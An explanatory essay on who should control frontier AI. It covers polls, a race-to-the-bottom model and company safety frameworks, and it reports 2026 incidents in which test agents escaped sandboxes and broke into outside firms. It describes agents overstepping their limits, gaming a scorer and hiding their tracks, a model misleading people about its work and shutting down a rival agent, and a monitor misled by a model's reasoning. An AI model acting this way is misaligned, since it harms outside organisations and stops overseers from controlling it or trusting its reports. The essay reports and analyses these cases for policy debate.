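# Whether advanced AI needs regulation, and whether companies or governments should control it

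## What is being built and what it means to control it

Governance of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is about who decides whether companies build the most capable AI systems, how those systems behave and who may use them. The dispute is over a small number of systems called frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that train them are called frontier developers and include Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google, which makes Gemini. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Adam Segal counts 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe.

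Private money pays for most of this work. According to Segal, the US government put roughly $3.3 billion into nondefense AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Public funding drove nuclear physics, space exploration and the early internet, which gave the government its own expertise in those fields. Companies have most of the expertise in AI, and Segal warns that a breakthrough or a serious weakness could catch governments unprepared.

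### Why people call it a new mind

A person writes the instructions in an ordinary computer program, so if it misbehaves, a programmer can look for the faulty line. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) explains that a frontier model has no such lines. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI. His essay is advocacy, but its account of how training works is standard.

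The model is a neural network, a mathematical structure made of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Engineers give the network a task and a score for how well it performs. A computer then repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score. The engineers choose the data, the score and the amount of computation, but not the individual weights, and they cannot tell just from looking at the weights what the finished model will do.

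Developers therefore find out much of what a model can do by testing it. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, for example, showed that frontier models could endanger the computer systems that banks and public infrastructure rely on. Dario Amodei, who heads the company, calls this a "discovery" in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He also admits that Anthropic's own safety rules have sometimes focused on the wrong things. When a developer fixes a list of requirements in advance, he writes, items that matter little can take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. What testing reveals also depends heavily on who does it and how much they can see. Some outside testers get only the finished product, while others, called embedded evaluators, work inside an AI company with access like an employee's.

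Frontier models also act as agents. A user sets a goal, and the model picks the steps and carries them out with software tools. The Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), reported in December that frontier models now solve complex, multistep problems on their own, and that some have carried out cyberattacks nobody authorized. Aguirre attributes the danger to the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. In March 2025 he wrote that existing systems fell short on at least one of these, a claim that is harder to defend now.

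AI models have also begun to help build other models. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors. In its full form, no human takes part. Amodei writes that AI already produces most of the code at major AI companies, which is a partial form of recursive self-improvement.

None of this requires a model to be conscious. A system that breaks into a hospital's computers in pursuit of some goal does the same damage whether or not it has any inner experience. "New mind" is shorthand for something that learns, pursues goals and surprises the people who made it. Some critics dislike the shorthand because it draws attention away from AI's owners. An older essay, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, cites the science-fiction author Ted Chiang's view that fear of AI is fundamentally fear of uncontrolled capitalism.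 That view is a useful reminder that every frontier model has an owner with something to gain, but it does not account for an intrusion that the owner never ordered. Aguirre calls superhuman AI "inherently uncontrollable" and a second species, which goes well past the evidence on present models because it is a forecast about more capable systems.

A separate question is whether people owe anything to an AI system for its own sake. If some models could suffer, there would be a case for rules against mistreating or deleting them, so whether models are conscious would matter a great deal. Such rules could conflict with human safety rules, because a duty to preserve a model is hard to reconcile with a duty to be able to shut it down. The leading proposals in Congress, as the Associated Press lists them, all aim to protect people.

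### Four kinds of control

"Control" can mean deciding whether to train a model, what values to give it, who may use it and for what, or when to switch it off. One party can hold some of these powers without the others.

In the United States, the developer decides whether to train a model. Federal law does not require licensing, which means getting government permission before training or releasing a model, though Amodei now wants the government to be able to block the release of models that fail outside tests. Governments influence the decision indirectly through the supply of chips. Training takes huge numbers of specialized chips, which only a handful of companies make, and the US restricts exports of the best ones to China. In China, Segal writes, companies and the state do not always want the same things, but the Communist Party sets long-term strategy and directs private effort toward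 it.

The choice of values is less visible. Developers decide what a model will refuse to do, whose instructions it follows when two people disagree, and what counts as harm. They do this through the examples and scores they use in training, and no American legislature or court approves the result. Their control is imperfect, because training toward a value does not guarantee that the model acquires it. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Even a perfectly aligned model can cause harm, because the people who direct it may want something bad for everyone else. Aguirre similarly argues that many of the risks would remain even if the technical problem of alignment were completely solved.

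Companies and governments have clashed most openly over how AI is used. A developer sets the terms of access and can cut a customer off. Segal thinks the largest companies could cut off weaker states in a quarrel over taxes or content rules. A powerful state can push back. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk even as Claude was supporting US military operations in Iran. The Pentagon evidently wanted to punish a company whose product it needed. A developer can also give up control over use by releasing open weights, which are model files that anyone can download, run and change. It then has no practical say over what people do with the copies.

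A developer can shut off a model that runs only on computers it owns or rents. The Associated Press reports that some members of Congress want to require certain companies to preserve a "kill switch", which suggests that keeping one is now largely up to the companies. But a switch helps only if somebody notices the trouble in time. Nat Purser, whose organization, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful. No one can shut off every copy of a model with open weights, because each person running a copy can stop only that one. Amodei suggests giving judges or a legal review panel an off switch for autonomous weapons, because a drone may carry out an unlawful order that trained soldiers might refuse.

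### The question and the main positions

The question is whether companies or governments should control advanced AI, or whether they should share control with each other and perhaps with the public. Amodei's answer is that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and that each needs checks on its power. He has an interest in both kinds of checks. His company, Anthropic, sells frontier models and can bear the cost of mandatory testing more easily than a newcomer could, and limits on government would have helped it against the Pentagon. Anthropic has also backed laws that bind it, including disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois.

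The case against company control starts with self-regulation, in which companies write, apply and enforce their own safety rules, alone or jointly. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord on AI with President Trump, who has encouraged "self-policing". The accord provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, but it is voluntary, so a signatory can abandon it without breaking the law.

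Government control has its own dangers. One is regulatory capture, in which a rule or agency comes to serve the firms it was meant to restrain. Another is discretionary power, which lets an official decide case by case with few fixed standards and little review. An official with such power over AI companies could favor allies and punish critics. A federal country must also decide which level of government should have control. In the United States, several states have passed AI laws, and members of Congress disagree about preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject.

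The gravest fear about both companies and governments is a power grab, in which officials, executives or both use their control over AI to gain power that the law, courts or voters can no longer check. Amodei imagines an automated drone army that obeys unlawful orders. He also cites a corporate precedent, the East India Company, which took on many of the functions of a state.

People who accept most of these facts still reach very different conclusions:

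- Elected government should prevail, because voters can remove a government and cannot remove a chief executive.
- Companies should keep limits of their own, even against the state, as Anthropic tried to do over surveillance and autonomous weapons.
- Neither should hold control alone, which is Amodei's position.
- Access should be spread widely, through open weights or through a publicly run alternative of the kind the Schneier on Security essay proposed.
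- Development should stop, at least at some threshold: Aguirre would rule out autonomous, general AI that is smarter than humans and keep narrower tools, while Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intelligence.

The positions overlap more than the list suggests. Even stopping requires choosing who is in control. Aguirre's plan relies on legal caps on computation and security features built into chips, so some authority would have to impose the caps and inspect the chips.

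### What the public thinks

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast and want the government to keep it under human control, but many trust neither party to handle it. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was about right. Democrats were more worried than Republicans (76% against 54%). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control, while only about half said the same of promoting innovation. Twenty-three percent trusted the Democratic Party more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party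 more, and 39% trusted neither.

Trust in government and trust in companies need separate questions, and Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, asked them that way. They surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center from 17 to 23 February 2026, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. One question was how much confidence people had in the US government to "regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively". The other was how much they had in US companies to "develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". The full answers, from the Pew Research Center (2026), were:

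| Confidence | In the US government to regulate AI effectively | In US companies to develop and use AI responsibly |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 1% | 2% |
| Quite a bit | 4% | 6% |
| Some | 20% | 25% |
| Not too much | 41% | 38% |
| None | 26% | 21% |
| Not sure | 7% | 6% |

Slightly more people had little or no confidence in government (67%) than in companies (59%). The two figures are hard to compare directly, because the question on government concerned competence and the one on companies concerned conduct. A person could think regulators are honest but ineffective. Answers about government also seem to depend on which party holds the White House. Between August 2024 and February 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share with little or no confidence in government regulation rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans.

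Distrust of the companies' leaders appears even greater. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in them. It also found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 30% would stop the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm by themselves (33%), so about half the public is more concerned about who controls AI than about whether anyone can control it.

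Poll results on who should control AI depend partly on whether respondents can choose more than one party. In December 2025, Fox News reported that 28% of voters wanted the tech industry to oversee AI, 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A May 2026 Fox News survey of 1,002 registered voters let people assign responsibility to more than one party, and 54% assigned a great deal of it to the tech industry and 51% to the federal government (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Respondents in a CBS News survey of 2,051 adults in September also wanted companies and government to manage AI together, and more of them wanted government to restrict its development than to promote it (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

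## Why unregulated development is thought dangerous

The case against leaving AI to the market borrows from the economics of pollution. A factory that dumps waste in a river saves money, and the people downstream pay for it. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Applied to frontier developers, the argument runs in four steps:

1. A developer gains a great deal from being first. Customers and investors go to whoever has the most capable model, and safety work uses time, staff and computation that could have gone into getting ahead.
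2. When a model causes an accident, most of the harm falls on others, such as the owners of a system that it breaks into.
3. Each developer therefore buys less safety than would be best for everyone. Good intentions do not fix this, because a developer that slows down alone loses ground while its rivals carry on.
4. Some accidents cannot be undone, so society cannot count on learning from them and writing the rules afterwards.

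Underspending on safety is a common market failure, and governments have often corrected it only after enough people were hurt. The argument for acting earlier with AI is that the harm could be irreversible. This is the most speculative part of the argument, since none of the incidents described below caused irreversible harm.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability *c*, between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

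Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger the maximum *μ*, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners, because dropping all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score.

Suppose *μ* = 2, *e* = 1, and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams start at full safety, and one considers lowering its safety by 0.01. That would raise its chance of winning by 0.01 ÷ 2, or 0.005, and winning instead of losing is worth 1, so the expected gain is 0.005. The cut would also add 0.01 to the risk of disaster, but only if that team wins. With two teams, it wins half the time, so the expected loss is also 0.005 and the team gains nothing by cutting safety. With three teams,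 it wins a third of the time, so the expected loss falls to about 0.0033 while the expected gain stays the same. Every team therefore cuts safety until *s* = *μ* ÷ (*en*), which here is two thirds, and the chance of disaster is one in three.

The formulas that Armstrong and his co-authors derive give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 2:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
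|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Three teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

Less intuitively, information about capabilities can increase the danger, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When all capabilities are public, the leader keeps only as much safety as its lead allows, which is the gap to the runner-up divided by the level of enmity, *e*. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3. Frontier developers are probably closest to the public case, because they advertise their AI systems' test scores. This result is not a reason to withhold safety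 information, since in the model the information that increases danger is about who is ahead.

These percentages show the direction of each factor's effect and are not forecasts. The model has one race and one winner, with no courts, customers or regulators. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also points out that the model assumes a disaster affects all firms equally. The teams in the model cut corners even though a disaster would wipe out everything they stood to gain. A real developer might survive an accident that ruined other people, which would give it even less reason for caution.

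*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a different model, in which rival firms deploy early however large the possible catastrophe. Ordinary investment theory recommends delay when a mistake would be expensive. But if the disaster would hit everyone, a firm that waits is still exposed to it and may lose the prize as well. Real developers are somewhat more cautious than the firms in the model. OpenAI, for example, delayed a model called Astra after the accident described below.

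### Abilities that nobody has tested for

Competition matters more because developers can't reliably foresee the dangers. Aircraft engineers can study decades of crashes, and insurers can set premiums using records of past fires. But a new AI ability has no accident record, and testers can miss dangers they haven't thought to look for.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, gives an example involving HAWK. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message or website is authentic. An international team, including researchers at Leiden University, designed it to withstand future quantum computers, which could break most of the schemes in use today. It was a candidate for a US government standard and had passed two rounds of expert review over two years.

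Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The Anthropic researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in that branch of cryptography and mostly gave it advice on managing the project. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected computation needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to attack. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery harmed no users.

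Anthropic says that only a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. Someone listing dangers then would have had little reason to include flaws in a quantum-resistant signature scheme. Amodei's complaint about fixed lists of requirements applies here, because a developer could have passed every test on such a list and still been surprised.

A test can also miss an ability that a model already has. Anthropic asked the same model to improve on known attacks against a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. In the first runs, the model reported that there was nothing to find. A researcher then sent it a few short messages telling it to look for original ideas, and it eventually made the best known attack 200 to 800 times faster. A tester who stopped after the first runs would have recorded that the model could not do this.

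Anthropic has a commercial interest in impressive results, but this one is easy to check because the company published code that carries out the HAWK attack. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) presents the discovery as both evidence of AI's promise and a challenge for digital security. The discovery was useful because the review process is meant to find flaws before deployment. But much depended on who found the flaw and when. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published in July. A criminal group that used a similar model to find a flaw in a cipher already in use would have had no reason to tell anyone.

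### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 four developers disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems. Most of the intrusions happened during tests of hacking ability, which developers run before release to learn what a model could do if misused.

The most serious case began when OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws (OpenAI, 2026). For the test, it reduced the models' usual refusals and ran them in an environment with no direct internet access. The models got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, from 11 to 13 July.

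Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, while OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask about its own data. OpenAI found evidence that its agents were the attackers on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

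*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI team noticed in May that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alarm led staff to an improvised message board the agents were using, but the on-call staff decided the test could continue. The agents went on to run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and download four private code repositories. They also entered a customer's account at another company, Modal Labs, and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems.

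OpenAI at first said that the agents had been looking for the answers to the test. Forlini reports that two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents could already produce answers without solving the problems as intended. The agents, about 700 of them, attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could hide what they had done. The correction shows the value of an outside investigation, although OpenAI requested this one and it covered only the week from 7 to 13 July.

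OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). Most of the activity OpenAI had reviewed was routine research, in which agents look up public information to answer questions. The agents had taken public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports that in the Census case an agent used login details it had found online. Transluce, an AI evaluation lab, reported that an agent apparently from OpenAI also tried and failed to hack a site belonging to the Education Department's civil rights office. OpenAI told the agencies only in the weeks before the disclosure, and none of them found any harm.

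News of an Australian case took longer to reach the government there. In June an OpenAI agent got past the access restrictions on a health statistics portal, and the company told the authorities on 10 September, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records.

The disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google all involve Irregular, a company that runs hacking tests for AI developers. In these tests, a model searches a fictional company's network for a hidden piece of information. The model was supposed to have no internet access, but Irregular's setup left the connection open. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, then added a fourth case in September. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another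 company during testing* reported that Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google confirmed three intrusions on 18 September.

| Model | Date of the incident | When the developer learned of it | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task |
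| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | April to July 2026 | 24 July | Took login details and user data from a real company and deleted records |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | April to July 2026 | 24 July | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, then entered a security company's database |
| Anthropic, internal research model | April to July 2026 | 24 July | Broke into one company, then stopped on recognizing that it was real |
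| Meta, reportedly Muse Spark 1.1 | Not disclosed | Late July | Entered an outside company's service and reportedly altered its systems |
| Google, Gemini | May 2026 | Late July | Entered three companies, stopping once it recognized that they were real |

Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar incident on 29 July, which meant that one contractor's mistake had affected four competing developers. Anthropic says that it and Irregular could have caught the problem sooner by checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran. Anthropic's first disclosure covered three victim organizations, and the two it managed to reach had not detected anything.

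Careless network settings caused some of this, but the models' behavior was also at fault. In July Anthropic compared itself favorably with OpenAI, saying that its own models had believed they were in a simulation and that the failure was mainly operational. It retracted much of that in September, after its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer evidence that the targets were real and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behavior as misalignment, a mixture of biased reasoning and recklessness, and admits that it found no sign of anything this severe in its tests before release. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

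The incidents fit much of the argument about externalities. Outsiders suffered most of the harm, while developers and their contractor controlled the precautions that would have prevented it. It is harder to show that competition was the cause, because none of these accounts describes anyone skipping a check to beat a rival, and organizations without competitors misconfigure networks too. The best evidence is indirect. After the breach, OpenAI said that it was tightening its controls "at the cost of research velocity", which is the trade-off in the race model, and it accepted slower research only after an accident.

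### Less time to correct mistakes

Safety rules usually improve through a slow cycle. Something goes wrong, investigators work out why, engineers fix it, and eventually a legislature may act. Recursive self-improvement could speed up AI development without speeding up this cycle. OpenAI's staff saw the first warning signs in May, and the company published its full report on 26 August. That three-month delay would be tolerable if each generation of models took a year to build. But if AI did most of the research and a generation took three weeks, developers would build about four more generations before the report came out.

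The other worry is that models could pass on their flaws to their successors. A model that writes training code or grades its successor's answers influences how that successor behaves. Training can reinforce bad behavior even when people are in charge. Axios reports that OpenAI sometimes rewarded models after they had solved tasks by forbidden means, which can make them more likely to do it again. With less human involvement, such a mistake could last longer.

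AI now writes code for the major companies, but coding is only part of research. Anthropic's work on AES better shows how the effort is divided between machines and people. The model needed one week to find its improved attack, with only three substantive messages from a person during the main three-day search. Two researchers then took almost a month to confirm that the attack was correct. Anthropic expects people to become the bottleneck in more and more research of this kind.

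Developers are responding by using AI for the checking as well. In its search for further incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, far more than human staff could read. But AI monitors can be misled. When Anthropic tested a new type of monitor on the old incidents, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that the targets were simulated.

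There are reasons to expect a slower acceleration than proponents of this argument assume. A computer can test an attack on a cipher quickly and with little computing power, whereas testing an idea for a frontier model may take many scarce chips. The AES result also depended on a person who refused to accept the model's first answer. AI can speed up repairs too, as when Hugging Face used its own AI agents to help stop OpenAI's. The danger depends on which side gains more, and Anthropic thinks the risk of falling behind is serious enough to support a coordinated limit on the pace of development.

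### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that superintelligence is approaching and compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that such technologies take decades to change the world because businesses and institutions adopt them slowly. A model's abilities have little effect until people use it, so slow adoption gives society time to adapt. They accept that competition can erode safety, but see this as a familiar problem that regulators can handle one industry at a time. They favor resilience, meaning defenses that limit damage whatever its source, over restrictions on who may build AI, which they fear would concentrate power. They are also known for a book debunking exaggerated claims about AI, so their reputations are tied to this view.

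The incidents partly support them. Ordinary engineering would have prevented most of the intrusions, and Anthropic believes none of its own would have happened if the test environments had been properly sealed. According to OpenAI's report, as quoted by CyberScoop, a model's tendency to compromise systems can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the settings of the public ChatGPT product. Hugging Face showed resilience by stopping the attack without knowing where it came from.

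But slow adoption protected nobody here, because the agents did their damage during development, before any customer had decided whether to use them. Resilience also varies between companies, since some did not notice an intruder. And a "normal" technology can still be regulated. Aircraft and medicines are normal in this sense, and both need official approval before sale. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the case for a permanent halt is weak, but the case for rules on sealed test environments and prompt reporting of accidents is about as strong as in any other hazardous industry.

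### Whether existing law is enough

Another reply is that existing law already covers these harms. People who suffer harm can sue, prosecutors can pursue hackers, and banks and hospitals have their own regulators. If developers expect to pay for the damage they cause, the argument goes, the externality disappears without a new agency. Officials did use existing powers after the Hugging Face breach, when fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding more information and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

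Liability works only if the victim knows about the harm and can identify who caused it. Some of Anthropic's victims learned of the intrusions from Anthropic, which could have kept quiet. Transluce found suspicious activity on the websites of several other government agencies but could not clearly attribute all of it to any developer. Even when everyone knows the facts, responsibility may be unclear. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and a court would have to decide how to divide the blame. Criminal law is also hard to apply, because hacking offenses generally require intent and nobody at these companies intended a break-in.

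The deeper problem with liability is that it only compensates for actual damage. If an agent tries to hack a government website and fails, little compensation is owed, although the attempt reveals a good deal about the risk. A catastrophe, on the other hand, could cost more than any developer owns, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot make the company weigh the whole loss in advance. Liability is most useful for accidents between these extremes that are visible, traceable and affordable. Sector law has a similar gap. A banking regulator can tell a bank how to protect itself, but usually has no say over how an AI company runs its tests.

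### Whether slowing down helps China

The most politically powerful objection to regulation is that it would slow American developers and let China take the lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out this position before criticizing it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. According to the pro-racing position, a country (normally the United States) should make speed its main goal, avoid rules that hold back its own developers and try to slow down its competitors. Its supporters assume that somebody else is racing or soon will be. American developers stand to benefit from this argument because it presents their freedom from regulation as a matter of national security.

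The objection is partly right, because an American law does not bind a Chinese company. A country that halted development for a long time would still face risks from AI built elsewhere, and it might lose its influence over how AI develops.

The race model shows the limits of the objection. When one team drops out, the others usually have less reason to cut corners. When everyone knows who is ahead, a larger lead lets the leader take more care and still win. Segal's count of notable models put the United States well ahead of China in 2024, which suggests that it had room to take more care, although the count is a crude measure and the figures are now old. Reducing enmity between the teams also lowers the risk, which is highest in the model when a competitor, such as a government, considers a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe. In the three-team example, halving enmity reduced the chance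 of disaster from 53% to 32%, even with all capabilities public. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore recommend building trust and negotiating agreements that let all sides take more precautions than they would alone.

The objection also depends on how much a particular rule would slow anyone down. A permanent halt would give up the entire lead. Checking that a test environment has no internet connection might take days, and investigating a breach takes far longer. Weak controls can also help a foreign rival, because a company that cannot keep secrets from its own test agents may be unable to protect them from a foreign intelligence service. In July, OpenAI's test agents read hundreds of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring.

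## How AI companies police themselves

In the United States, the company that builds a frontier model makes most of the safety decisions about it. The company sets out its rules in a safety framework, a published document listing the dangers it will test for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other leading developers followed, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A company writes its framework, tests each new model against it, decides whether to release the model, and reports what it chooses to. At most of these steps, someone could stop a dangerous model, but they would usually have to sacrifice something to do so.

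### Writing the framework

Executives and directors at AI companies set the limits on their own models. A strict limit is easy to adopt when no model has reached it yet. Once one of their products does, keeping the limit would mean holding back the product, and they can loosen the limit instead.

Anthropic's policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter precautions at each level. In 2023 the company promised to define level 4 before it reached level 3, so that it would know what the next danger looked like. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections, because tests suggested the model might help a novice make a biological weapon. By then the company had removed the promise from the policy. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 version was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic added that its policy contained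 capability thresholds for level 4, but the policy lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" that the company had also originally promised.

In a larger change, version 3.0, from early 2026, dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that a model was safe enough. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from the stricter measures it thinks every developer should have to take, which it has not committed to taking alone. The blogger thezvi, a frequent critic of the industry who nonetheless rates Anthropic's safety culture above its rivals', called the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The new version did add risk reports every three to six months, and it requires senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, to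 approve big advances in capability.

The argument for the change is that a developer that stops alone falls behind its competitors, and Anthropic has said that "you can't do safety from second place". OpenAI used similar reasoning in April 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest.

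### Testing and objecting

Safety staff see the test results first and can raise an alarm, but a manager with a launch date to meet usually decides whether to stop. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that OpenAI employees warned management months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not adequately monitoring its new models during tests. The employees were reportedly told that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Competition is one of the main reasons for a tight schedule, so this is stronger evidence that competition weakened safety than anything in the companies' own accounts.

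An employee who gets no answer can go over a manager's head, talk to outsiders or resign. Each is risky. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face breach. He replied that talking to METR was his job.

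Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this without seeing the policies and the messages. The company has real secrets to protect, and an engineer accused of hiding a recording device in one of its conference rooms was arrested the same day. But an outside evaluator is of little use if staff may tell it only what the company approves. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The effect is the same whichever account is right, because any employee who deals with an evaluator now has to think about losing their job.

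David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in the same week. He said that the companies were not being nearly careful enough and that new rules would achieve little without a stronger safety culture. According to thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, his worries were fairly ordinary and had little to do with human extinction. That makes his complaint harder to dismiss as a disagreement about the distant future.

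Outside evaluators are not company employees, but they rely on the company for access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part voluntarily. Evaluators who rely on voluntary access can publish criticism but cannot block a release, and a company that dislikes their criticism does not have to invite them back.

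### Deciding and reporting

Senior executives and, at some companies, the board make the final decision on whether to release a model. If they hold it back, they could lose revenue and perhaps fall behind competitors. They can also persuade themselves more easily than anyone else that a borderline test result is good enough.

Withholding a model from release does not remove all of the danger, because developers use their models internally first. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, so a decision not to release would not have prevented the attack. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticized Anthropic for creating a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules on internal use. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces that criticism and the reply by Amodei, who listed costly choices such as delaying Claude Mythos and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies.

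Companies then report on themselves. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) estimates a "very low, but not fully negligible" chance that the company's deployed models would act against their instructions in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* describes some of the behavior behind the change. In controlled experiments designed to bring out dangerous tendencies, Claude Mythos 5 misled people about the quality of its work and shut down a competing AI agent.

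A company that publishes such findings about its own product is not hiding everything, but its conclusion may still be unsound. METR examined Anthropic's conclusion in October 2026 in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

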